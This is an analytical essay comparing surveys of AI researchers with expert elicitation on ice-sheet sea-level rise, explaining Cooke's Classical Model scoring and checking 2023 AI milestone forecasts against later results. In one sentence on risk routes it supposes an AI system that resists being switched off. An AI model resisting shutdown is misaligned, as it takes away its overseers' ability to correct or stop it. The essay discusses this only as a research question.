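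Respondents should give consistent forecasts whether they are asked how many years it will take to reach a fixed probability or how probable the event is within a fixed number of years. Someone who gives a 50% chance within 17 years should give a little more than 50% for 20 years. But in 2023, people given fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. The widely quoted date of 2047 comes from averaging the two groups. In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate.

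The formats differ by more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts used the same mixture of formats in both years, so the difference between formats does not explain that shift. Even the more cautious format's forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers' expectations changed than of the date they expect.

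Changing "tasks" to "occupations" made an even bigger difference. Some respondents estimated when full automation of labor would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. High-level machine intelligence has almost the same definition, but with "task" in place of "occupation". A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job made up of those tasks, so full automation should come at most slightly later. But respondents gave it a 50% chance by 2116, about 70 years after high-level machine intelligence. The gap was about 75 years in the 2016 survey and more than a century in 2022.

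Grace and colleagues cannot say what causes this, partly because the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the people asked about high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about full automation first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may make full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have associated occupations with physical work, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

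The survey also provides a third way to estimate a date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating that pace gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about high-level machine intelligence and far from the 93 years for full automation. This suggests that something about the occupations question leads respondents to give unusually late dates, though it doesn't show that the earlier date is correct, since an area of AI research is not the whole economy.

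When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, adding an example about biased AI systems did not affect the answers. Still, Grace and colleagues accept that when trivial changes to a question change the answers a lot, even the average answer to any one version is a poor guide to the truth.

The ice-sheet study has no comparable results because its organisers did not vary the wording. Bamber and colleagues used identical questions at both workshops so that they could pool the answers. They gave all the experts fixed probabilities and asked for the matching sea-level rise in millimetres. To test the effect of format, they could have given half the experts a fixed rise, such as 29 cm, and asked how likely Greenland's contribution was to exceed it. Glaciologists may be less sensitive to format than AI researchers because they have physical quantities to reason from,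 but the study offers no evidence either way.

### Percentages and odds

The largest framing effect in this field comes from a public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute ran it alongside a 2022 tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the risks of global disasters. When members of the public gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", after reading examples of rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

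These are very different risks for a policymaker. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530.

The respondents were not AI researchers. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, and Grace and colleagues both describe them as college graduates, and Williams adds that they were largely from the UK and the US. Grace and colleagues report a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude for risks from AI specifically. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee wrote in a personal capacity that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to handling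 probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that even a drop of three or four orders of magnitude would transform the estimates.

The experiment also changed both the answer format and the examples. The people who answered in odds had seen examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, which may have drawn their answers towards tiny numbers. Or the odds format alone may have had this effect, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Commenters on the announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One suggested testing this by pairing percentages with examples of rare events and odds with everyday examples, such as a coin landing tails.

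We have older reasons to distrust very small probabilities. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about follow-up work to the tournament, the institute's staff explain that people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks them about it, and then give it too much weight once they start thinking about it. If that is right, merely asking about extinction raises the answers somewhat.

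AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that its respondents say 5% when they mean something far smaller. A person who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they meant tiny numbers. AI Impacts knows of only one experiment that found the effect, and even if others confirm it, the odds format may not be the more reliable one. People who think hard about AI risk have presumably come across other rare events for comparison, yet they give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's.

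The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because it applies equally to the college graduates. Their median was also 5% when they answered in percentages, and they too could have entered 0% or 1% if they had meant one in a million, yet their answers fell by a factor of 750,000 in the other format. Perhaps they had no definite number in mind and made one up to suit the form, in which case neither answer was what they really meant. The evidence from people who have thought hard about the subject is better, but, like Field's respondents, they may have been worried before they began thinking about it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect could occur among AI researchers, but suggest that their quantitative training may make it smaller.

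The ice-sheet format avoids this difficulty. The glaciologists gave the value that sea-level rise had a 5% chance of exceeding, which is a probability people can reason about, and they did not have to put a number on a very small one. However, this means they gave no direct judgment of what a one-in-a-thousand outcome would look like.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts who regularly make forecasts about AI. In November 2025, one of the panel's questions led to a public dispute. The panellists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and predicted what percentage of the panel would say then that each description best matched reality.

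In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. A critic thought even this was close to human-level AI and wanted an option for less progress. One of the report's authors replied that panellists were choosing the nearest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that others had complained that the slow scenario had already come true.

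The author was right about what the options covered. But when the least capable system among them is already impressive, readers may assume it is the minimum they should expect. The institute could test this by giving some panellists a different set of scenarios. The author said that the panel's surveys include tests of framing and that the results will follow.

The critic also objected that the institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, when the experts had predicted a share of votes. Suppose a panellist is certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and that 70% of the panel will vote for "moderate" and 30% for "rapid". The panellist should then answer 30% for "rapid", despite having no doubt about what will happen.

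A predicted vote share equals a probability only if the panel will be unanimous whichever scenario comes true and the panellist reports the average of the vote shares that seem possible. Someone who is 51% sure of unmistakably rapid progress, and otherwise expects almost none, would then answer 51%. With the same beliefs, a panellist who reports the most likely vote share would answer 100%. The author at first defended calling the results probabilities, arguing that asking people to predict one another's judgments is an established method and lets the institute reward accuracy. But by early December the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

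### What better questions could fix

Many of ESPAI's problems are easy to fix. AI Impacts could ask about extinction and disempowerment separately, and define disempowerment by things an observer could check, such as whether elected governments can still shut down the most powerful AI systems. It could set the same time limit in every version and state a condition as the ice-sheet organisers did, for example that high-level machine intelligence arrives in 2035. Since it already assigns wordings at random, it could also have some respondents answer in odds, with and without examples of rare events, to learn whether AI researchers react as the college graduates did. The main drawback is added length, which matters in such a short survey.

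Other problems come from the subject of the questions. Glaciologists can split Greenland's contribution into three processes and know that nothing is missing, because all ice gained or lost falls under one of them. Researchers can ask about one route by which AI could end human control of the future at a time, such as an engineered virus or a system that resists being switched off, but nobody has a complete list, so they can't be sure that the routes add up to the whole risk. The Greenland experts also started from measured ice flows, whereas no one has observed even a small case of human extinction to extrapolate from.

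Misunderstandings are also harder to repair in surveys of AI researchers. When four glaciologists estimated the wrong kind of discharge, the organisers could use a physical model to convert their estimates to the right kind. No model can convert a researcher's 5% for "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" into a figure for extinction alone, so AI Impacts would have to ask the researcher again.

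Better wording also wouldn't show which of two conflicting answers to believe. We will eventually learn whether 17 or 34 years was the better estimate for high-level machine intelligence, but we will learn very little about which extinction estimate was better. If humanity is still here in 2100, someone who gave a 5% chance of extinction will have assigned a probability of 95% to what happened, and someone who said 1 in 15 million will have assigned almost 100%. Survival would favour the smaller estimate by a factor of only about 1.05, although the two estimates differ by a factor of 750,000.

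## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Because nobody can yet check forecasts of the ice in 2100, the organisers of the 2018 workshops tested glaciologists on other questions about ice, whose answers were known. They used the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Analysts score each expert on these "seed questions" from the expert's own field, then use the scores to weight that expert's other judgments. The name comes from classical statistical testing, because analysts treat each expert as a hypothesis and measure how well the true answers fit it.

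### Icelandic glaciers and other seeds

One seed question in the first ice-sheet elicitation, by Bamber and Aspinall (2013), asked experts to estimate the "2009/2010 average climatic balance" of Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps, in kilograms per square metre. This is roughly what the glaciers gained from snowfall minus what they lost through melting. As with sea-level rise, the experts gave a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value. Few glaciologists would remember the figure, but a specialist can estimate it from what they know about Iceland's weather and about glaciers elsewhere, and can judge how far off the estimate might be. Bamber and colleagues reprinted the question as an example in the briefing note for the 2018 experts, who answered 16 seed questions.

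The best seed questions ask for forecasts in the experts' own subject, because nobody can have seen the answer. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of asking in November about childhood vaccination figures that will appear in an official report in December. Past measurements from the same subject, or forecasts from a neighbouring one, are reasonable substitutes. Hanea and Nane regard past measurements from a neighbouring subject as a last resort.

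Analysts also have to stop experts from looking up the answers. Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2017), in *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, put seed questions to specialists during live calls. For one question, the specialists had to forecast the rate of confirmed campylobacter infections that a report would give for the European Union in 2012. For the study's main questions, they had four weeks and could consult any source. The test therefore measured their judgment without the sources they could use for the final estimates.

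General-knowledge questions don't work for scoring experts, although they would be easier to write. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reports that people's performance on such questions does not predict how well they judge quantities in their own field.

### From sixteen answers to a p-value

An expert's three values divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals: below the 5% value, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% value, and above it. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth falls into these intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analysts count how often it did so over n seed questions and write the observed shares as s. They then calculate

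T = 2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the four intervals and an empty interval contributes nothing. When the observed shares match p exactly, T is zero, and it grows as they move apart. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent of one another, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a T at least as large as the one observed.

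With 16 seeds, a perfect judge of uncertainty would expect 0.8, 7.2, 7.2 and 0.8 truths in the four intervals. The nearest whole numbers are 1, 7, 7 and 1, which give

T = 2 × [2 ln(0.0625 / 0.05) + 14 ln(0.4375 / 0.45)] ≈ 0.10

and a p-value of about 0.99. For an overconfident expert, the truths might fall 4, 4, 4 and 4, so that half of them lie outside ranges that should contain nine in ten. Then

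T = 2 × [8 ln(0.25 / 0.05) + 8 ln(0.25 / 0.45)] ≈ 16.3

and the p-value is about 0.001.

An expert can't get a high score by giving enormous ranges. If the ranges contain all 16 true values, the expert's p-value is at most 0.34, because one or two values should have fallen outside.

The score depends only on which interval contains the true value. A true value just above the expert's 95th percentile counts the same as one ten times higher, although the difference could matter a lot to someone building a sea wall. Hanea and Nane also describe two imaginary experts who gave identical ranges for ten seed questions and differed only in four medians. The expert whose four medians were exactly right scored only 0.39, while the other scored 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as below it.

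Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts shouldn't give much weight to differences between reasonably good scores. They would treat any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good calibration. They also show that the chi-square approximation is poor with ten seed questions. It works well with a hundred, but that is far more than any workshop could cover.

### Informativeness, the combined score and the cutoff

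The second score measures informativeness, or how concentrated an expert's distributions are. For each question, the analysts find the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and, for a seed, the truth. They extend it by 10% at each end and compare each expert's distribution with a flat one over the whole interval. If rᵢ is the share of the interval's length that lies in the expert's i-th part, the information score is

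I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

and the analysts average it over the questions.

For a percentage, which can range from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane calculate that an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14. Halving the width of the expert's range adds only about 0.6. The score also depends on how the expert spreads probability within the range. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, despite spanning 60 points, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

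An expert's combined score is the p-value multiplied by the information score, or zero if the p-value is below a cutoff. Each expert's weight is their combined score divided by the panel's total. P-values can differ by a factor of millions and information scores usually by a factor of two or three, so the weights depend mostly on accuracy. Informativeness mainly separates experts who are about equally accurate.

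Analysts often choose the cutoff by trial. They remove the least accurate expert, recalculate the pooled distribution and its score on the seed questions, and repeat until they find the best-scoring pool. In 2018 this would have set the cutoff at 0.399 and given weight to only two experts. Bamber and colleagues used 0.01 instead, which kept eight, because they wanted wider representation. The eight-expert pool did almost as well on the seed questions, with a combined score of 0.48 compared with 0.49 for the two-expert pool.

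### Why honesty pays in the long run

An expert who knows about the scoring might try to look better informed by stating ranges that are too narrow. Suppose the expert privately thinks the stated ranges have a 70% chance of containing the truth, instead of 90%. Over many seeds, the expert should then expect shares of about 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15, which make T grow by about 0.31 per seed. After 100 seeds, T would be around 31, with a p-value of about one in a million. The narrower ranges would increase informativeness only modestly, and the expert would fall far below the cutoff and get no weight.

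An expert who states true beliefs expects the shares to settle at p. T then stays small however many seeds there are, and the p-value averages about one half. *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2016) proves more generally that, in the long run, experts maximise their expected score if and only if they state what they really believe. A score with this property is called an asymptotically strictly proper scoring rule.

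The cutoff matters because informativeness has no upper limit. An expert could in principle offset any p-value, however tiny, by moving the three values close enough together to raise the information score. With a cutoff, that expert gets zero. The theory requires a positive cutoff but doesn't specify which, so Bamber and colleagues could choose 0.01.

Sixteen questions are too few to count as a long run, so an expert can still gain slightly by overstating their certainty. For an expert with bell-shaped beliefs and an information score of about 1, a rough calculation suggests that stating ranges an eighth too narrow would raise the expected score by a few per cent. Few glaciologists would notice such a small incentive, let alone act on it. A bigger limitation is that the rule rewards honesty about beliefs, and an honest expert can still be badly overconfident, which only the scores can show.

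### The scores of the 2018 panel

Of the 20 glaciologists in the published table of scores, 12 fell below the cutoff of 0.01. The eight who passed are listed here, identified by the numbers Bamber and colleagues gave them, with products recalculated from the published scores.

| Expert | P-value | Information score on the seeds | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.399 | 1.32 | 0.527 | 0.30 |
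| 3 | 0.517 | 0.95 | 0.491 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.147 | 1.28 | 0.188 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.090 | 1.68 | 0.151 | 0.09 |
| 27 | 0.090 | 1.51 | 0.135 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.090 | 1.41 | 0.126 | 0.07 |
| 24 | 0.036 | 1.96 | 0.070 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.026 | 1.68 | 0.044 | 0.03 |

The products add up to about 1.73. Dividing 0.527 and 0.491 by this total gives the weights of 0.30 and 0.28, so two experts had almost 60% of the total weight. Expert 3 was the more accurate of the two, but expert 14 got slightly more weight because they were more informative.

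The expert with the lowest p-value on the panel, about 0.00000001, gave 90% ranges that contained only four of the 16 true answers, when they should have contained about 14. This count is inferred from the p-value, which is often possible because 16 seeds allow only certain p-values. The most informative expert on the seeds, with a score of 2.44, had a p-value of 0.000007. Both experts gave narrow ranges that were usually wrong, which is a strong argument for testing experts.

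The ice-sheet panel did about as well as experts in earlier studies. On the panel, 14 of the 20 experts (70%) had p-values below 0.05, compared with 73% of the 322 experts whose scores Hanea and Nane collected from earlier studies. The comparison slightly understates how well the glaciologists did, because most earlier studies used fewer seed questions, which makes a low p-value harder to get. Six of the 13 Americans passed, which Bamber and colleagues say is a high number for a study of this kind.

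Passing did not require especially good calibration either. Expert 3's 90% ranges contained 15 of the 16 true values, but those of expert 14, who had the most weight, contained only 12. That is more than twice as many misses as 90% ranges should produce. Expert 24 passed with only 10 true values inside the ranges. A stricter cutoff would have removed such experts, but a cutoff of 0.1 would have left only three people.

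The differences in weight among those who passed are harder to defend. Experts 8 and 14 both gave ranges that contained 12 of the 16 true values, and expert 8 was almost as informative as expert 14, yet expert 8 got 0.11 of the weight and expert 14 got 0.30. They differed in how the true values were spread. For expert 14, two fell below the ranges and two above, and the other 12 split evenly around the medians. For expert 8, three fell outside the ranges on one side and one on the other, and the other 12 split eight to four. Perhaps expert 8 leans slightly in one direction, but 12 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 39% of the time. Hanea and Nane rightly advise against reading much into such differences, but the weights in the Classical Model are proportional to them.

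No single seed question determined the pool's score. When Bamber and colleagues removed the seeds one at a time, the pool's p-value ranged from 0.29 to 0.66, compared with 0.63 for all 16 seeds. When they removed the experts one at a time, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.63.

### What sixteen seeds miss in the tail

The 95th percentile matters most for coastal planning, but the seed questions test it least. If an expert's 95th percentiles are exactly right, an average of 0.8 of the 16 true answers will fall above them, and there is a 44% chance that none will. If each answer instead has a 10% chance of falling above, so that the expert understates the risk by half, there is still a 19% chance that none will.

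An expert can pass even with clearly bad upper limits. If four of the 16 truths lie above the 95% values, none lie below the 5% values and the rest divide evenly around the medians, the p-value is 0.037. That is above the 2018 cutoff, even though 25% of the truths exceeded limits that only 5% should exceed. An analyst would need roughly 150 seeds to reliably distinguish a 5% exceedance rate from a 10% rate, but experts tire long before answering that many. Cooke and Goossens say fatigue sets in after two hours.

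The seeds barely test how well the experts judge rarer outcomes. The experts never gave a 99th percentile, and if they had, a well-calibrated expert would on average have had only 0.16 of the 16 true values fall above it. To complete the distribution for each process, the analysts spread an expert's last 5% of probability evenly between the 95% value and the upper end of the extended interval. That upper end is a little beyond the highest value that anyone on the panel gave, and everything above it has a probability of zero. So an expert with no weight can still affect how far the tail reaches. No expert judged the shape of the curve there, so a planner who reads a one-in-a-hundred or one-in-a-thousand sea level from it is relying mostly on this convention.

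### Does the skill carry over to 2100?

Good scores on the seed questions are useful only if they predict good judgment about the future of the ice. Cooke and Goossens admit that if differences between experts did not persist beyond the seeds, it would "cast a long shadow over performance-based combination". They respond that relevant measurements must exist wherever there is real expertise, since experts would otherwise have had nothing to learn from. They also ask whoever commissions the study whether someone who was confidently wrong wherever the truth is known should have as much influence as someone who was accurate.

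Kurowicka and colleagues point out that some scientists with high reputations judge uncertainty poorly. They compare the procedure to weighting climate models by how well the models reproduce twentieth-century temperatures. The comparison is apt, but the same doubt applies to the models, because one that fits the twentieth century may lack a process that will matter later.

The less the seeds resemble the real questions, the more an expert's skill has to generalize. Cooke and Goossens describe a Dutch property study in which the seeds were 16 office-rent indices for large cities. The real questions were about rents in the investment firm's own buildings, and the answers were known a year later. Over all 31 quantities, seeds included, the performance-weighted forecast had a p-value of 0.82. This is encouraging, but one year is a short horizon, and rents in the same country tend to follow similar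 trends.

A study of Dutch dikes is closer to the ice-sheet problem. Its seeds were ratios of predicted to measured water levels when the water stood about 2 metres above the baseline, and the experts then had to judge the same ratio for levels above 3.5 metres. They had to extrapolate from ordinary floods to extreme ones, but the quantity and the physics were familiar. In a study of space debris, the seeds were the numbers of tracked fragments that entered orbit each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers fluctuated. Cooke and Goossens call that choice of seeds unsuccessful because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply.

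Researchers have tested whether skill carries over to other questions by using some of a study's seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the pooled judgment. They did this mainly to learn whether weighting beats a plain average. The held-back questions also have measurable answers, so this cross-validation can show that an expert who judges one recent measurement well tends to judge another well, but not that the expert will be right about a collapse with no modern precedent.

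Some members of the Classical Model community also have doubts. Hanea and Nane, who recommend the method, write that analysts do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. They also cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities vary together. The 2018 experts did both tasks, and their quantile scores set the weights for both.

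The experts' written reasons from 2018 suggest why recent measurements might be a poor guide. Bamber and colleagues asked all 22 experts whether the trends of recent decades were mainly natural variability or a response to outside forcing such as greenhouse gases. For Greenland, their answers added up to 19.2 for outside forcing and 2.8 for natural variability. For West Antarctica, the totals were 10.8 for outside forcing and 11.2 for natural variability. Two glaciologists can know the satellite record equally well, and score equally well on seed questions about it, but still disagree about what caused the ice loss, and the cause determines how the ice will respond to another few degrees of warming.

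Seed questions therefore give a stronger reason to exclude experts than to give them more weight. An expert whose 90% ranges missed 12 of 16 measured quantities is probably overconfident in general, and it is hard to see why that would change when the question is about 2100. An expert whose ranges contained 15 of 16 has shown good judgment about recent, measurable things. This is much weaker evidence that the expert's 95% value for East Antarctica is high enough, because that value depends on mechanisms about which nobody has had any feedback.

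### The missing test in AI surveys

Without seed questions, AI Impacts cannot tell a well-calibrated ESPAI respondent from a badly calibrated one. Suppose two researchers each give a 5% chance of extinction. Other events that the first researcher gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, while those the second gives a 5% chance happen 30% of the time. Their extinction estimates still count equally in the survey's median. Checking the answers for contradictions doesn't help, since someone can be consistent and still badly calibrated.

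Background facts such as citation counts and years in the field are no substitute for these scores. They may indicate knowledge, but Cooke and Goossens warn that the people who know a subject in most detail are sometimes not the best at quantifying their uncertainty. If AI researchers are like the 322 experts in earlier elicitations, well over half would get a p-value below 0.05 on questions from their own field, and ESPAI gives no way to tell which ones. It is also unclear whether their errors would raise or lower the result, because an overconfident researcher may answer 0% or 70%.

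Scoring the extinction question would be difficult, because the Classical Model in its usual form requires quantiles of a measurable quantity. Cooke designed a version for yes-or-no events, in which experts sort events into groups such as "10% likely" and "20% likely", but Hanea and Nane say that it requires many more seeds and that analysts have seldom used it. They also advise asking seeds in the same format as the real questions. To find out whether events that a researcher calls 5% likely happen closer to 5% or 10% of the time, an analyst would need about 150 events that the researcher had rated 5% likely, which is too many for a 16-minute survey.

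The date questions are much better suited to scoring. Respondents who estimated years for fixed probabilities in effect gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, so the Classical Model would need only a small change, with interval probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Milestones that AI systems have since reached could serve as seeds, though leaving out unmet ones would favour people who expected fast progress. But those seeds would test how well researchers predict what AI can do, and a researcher could be excellent at that yet have no particular insight into whether people will keep control of it. The two questions differ at least as much as a question about an Icelandic glacier in 2010 differs from one about the Antarctic ice sheets in 2100.

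## What AI forecasts that can be checked show

ESPAI's 2023 round could supply seed questions for AI researchers. In that round, AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous mathematics problem. AI has since done some of them.

Grace and colleagues asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less ...", even if no lab wanted to. Each task received around 250 estimates. The combined forecast gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033. The mathematics problem was the last to reach an even chance, in 2050.

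### Milestones that AI has reached

The table sets the combined forecast for seven of the tasks beside the state of AI in late 2026.

| Task | Year with a 50% chance, as forecast in 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Met in September 2026 |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | Partly met |
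| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | No known case |
| Find and patch a security flaw in a popular open-source project | 2033 or earlier | Met in 2025 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2033 or earlier | Met in 2025 |
| Build a website that processes payments | 2028 or earlier | Almost certainly met |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | 2028 or earlier | Almost certainly met |

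The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. To meet the milestone, an AI system given a list of such problems must "solve one without more input from humans". In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI had set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others, a list very close to the milestone's. According to the company's account, as quoted by Willison (2026), the agents needed about 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

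The 2023 forecast was therefore 24 years too late. The next round of the survey, in December 2024, was no more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054.

There is some dispute over whether the system worked "without more input from humans". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on the problem, with help from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, among others. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt after hearing about their work, and that it did not answer when asked whether the model had been trained on their drafts. If it had, that human help came before the model received the task. The milestone excludes only help given after that point, so on the most natural reading OpenAI's result meets it.

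The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a more famous problem but a worse match. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge found it together with Anthropic's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This proof alone would not have met the milestone because it involved a good deal of human input.

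The milestone on publishable theorems has a similar complication, because its wording includes "generating the theorems to prove". In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, but they were largely solutions to open problems, so mathematicians had already decided what was worth proving.

The milestone is to perform as well as the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. In December 2025 the start-up Axiom reported that its system had solved all 12 of that year's problems, eight of them by about the end of the exam. The milestone has no time limit. It also doesn't require anyone to enter the contest, since a lab that can settle Navier–Stokes could surely match the best students within a year.

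Researchers expected the security milestone to be reached last of the 33 tasks they thought likely by 2033. In August 2025, at the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems working on their own found 18 real flaws in open-source software, in addition to those the organisers had planted, and produced 11 patches. The last two tasks in the table are ordinary programming jobs. By April 2026, Todd notes, AI systems could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people three hours, which makes the forecast of 2028 or earlier look reasonable or slightly late.

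### Why the milestones are a poor test so far

Analysts could use the glaciologists' formula for T, with p = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), to score the respondents who gave 10%, 50% and 90% years. If a researcher gave 2027, 2032 and 2045 for the security milestone, the true date, 2025, would fall in the first of the four intervals, before the 10% year.

The trouble is that each respondent judged only four tasks. If two dates fall in each of the middle intervals, T is about 1.8 and the p-value 0.62. If one date falls in each of the four intervals, T and the p-value are exactly the same, although this researcher's 80% ranges missed half the time. Four tasks can expose only a terrible forecaster. When all four dates fall before the 10% years,

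T = 2 × 4 × ln(1 / 0.1) ≈ 18.4

and the p-value is about 0.0004.

Even that result would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the test assumes that the tasks are independent. General-purpose models have improved at mathematics, programming and computer security at the same time, and for many of the same reasons. A researcher who misjudged this trend would be wrong about all four tasks. If the tasks were perfectly correlated, a well-calibrated researcher would have a 10% chance of seeing all four arrive early, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. Asking each person about more tasks would help only a little. If the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, all 39 tasks together provide as much evidence as 39 / (1 + 38 × 0.5), or about two, independent tasks.

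A shared error can also change direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The analysis found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. An analyst who weighted forecasters by their scores in 2021 might have favoured those who expected slower progress, just before a period when progress was faster than they expected.

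Scoring only the tasks that have been met can make good forecasts look wrong, because the tasks that arrive early are the first to get a date. Suppose a perfectly calibrated researcher judged 100 tasks in 2023 and gave each a 10% year of 2026, meaning a 10% chance of being met by the end of that year. By then about ten tasks have been met, all in the first interval. An analyst who scores only those ten gets a p-value below one in a billion. Including the unmet tasks corrects this, because about ten of the 100 were met by their 10% year, as the researcher predicted.

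For respondents who gave probabilities for fixed periods, the first deadline is usually 2033. But the first ESPAI round, in 2016, used the same two formats, so its ten-year deadline fell in 2026. AI Impacts could now check those forecasts for every task, met or unmet, which would remove the bias toward early arrivals. Researchers' forecasts may also prove more accurate than the Millennium milestone suggests, because respondents in 2016 expected faster progress than those in 2022 and 2023 on 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared.

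Someone would still have to decide which tasks are feasible. One milestone is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played, perhaps 50,000 in a career. DeepMind's AlphaGo probably played a hundred million. A lab might be able to reach this milestone but never try. Another milestone is to produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift, which would take a listening test to check. Grace and colleagues also kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI could already do it, and a task that was feasible before the survey can't be used to score a forecast of when it will become feasible. The answers to the glaciologists' seed questions were measured quantities, so nobody had to argue about them.

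### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided several of these problems in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The tournament had 172 questions, many with fixed dates and measurable answers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

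The two groups still disagreed about AI after four months. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the experts, who knew the most about the subject, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. That was about eight times the 0.38% estimate from the superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

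| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

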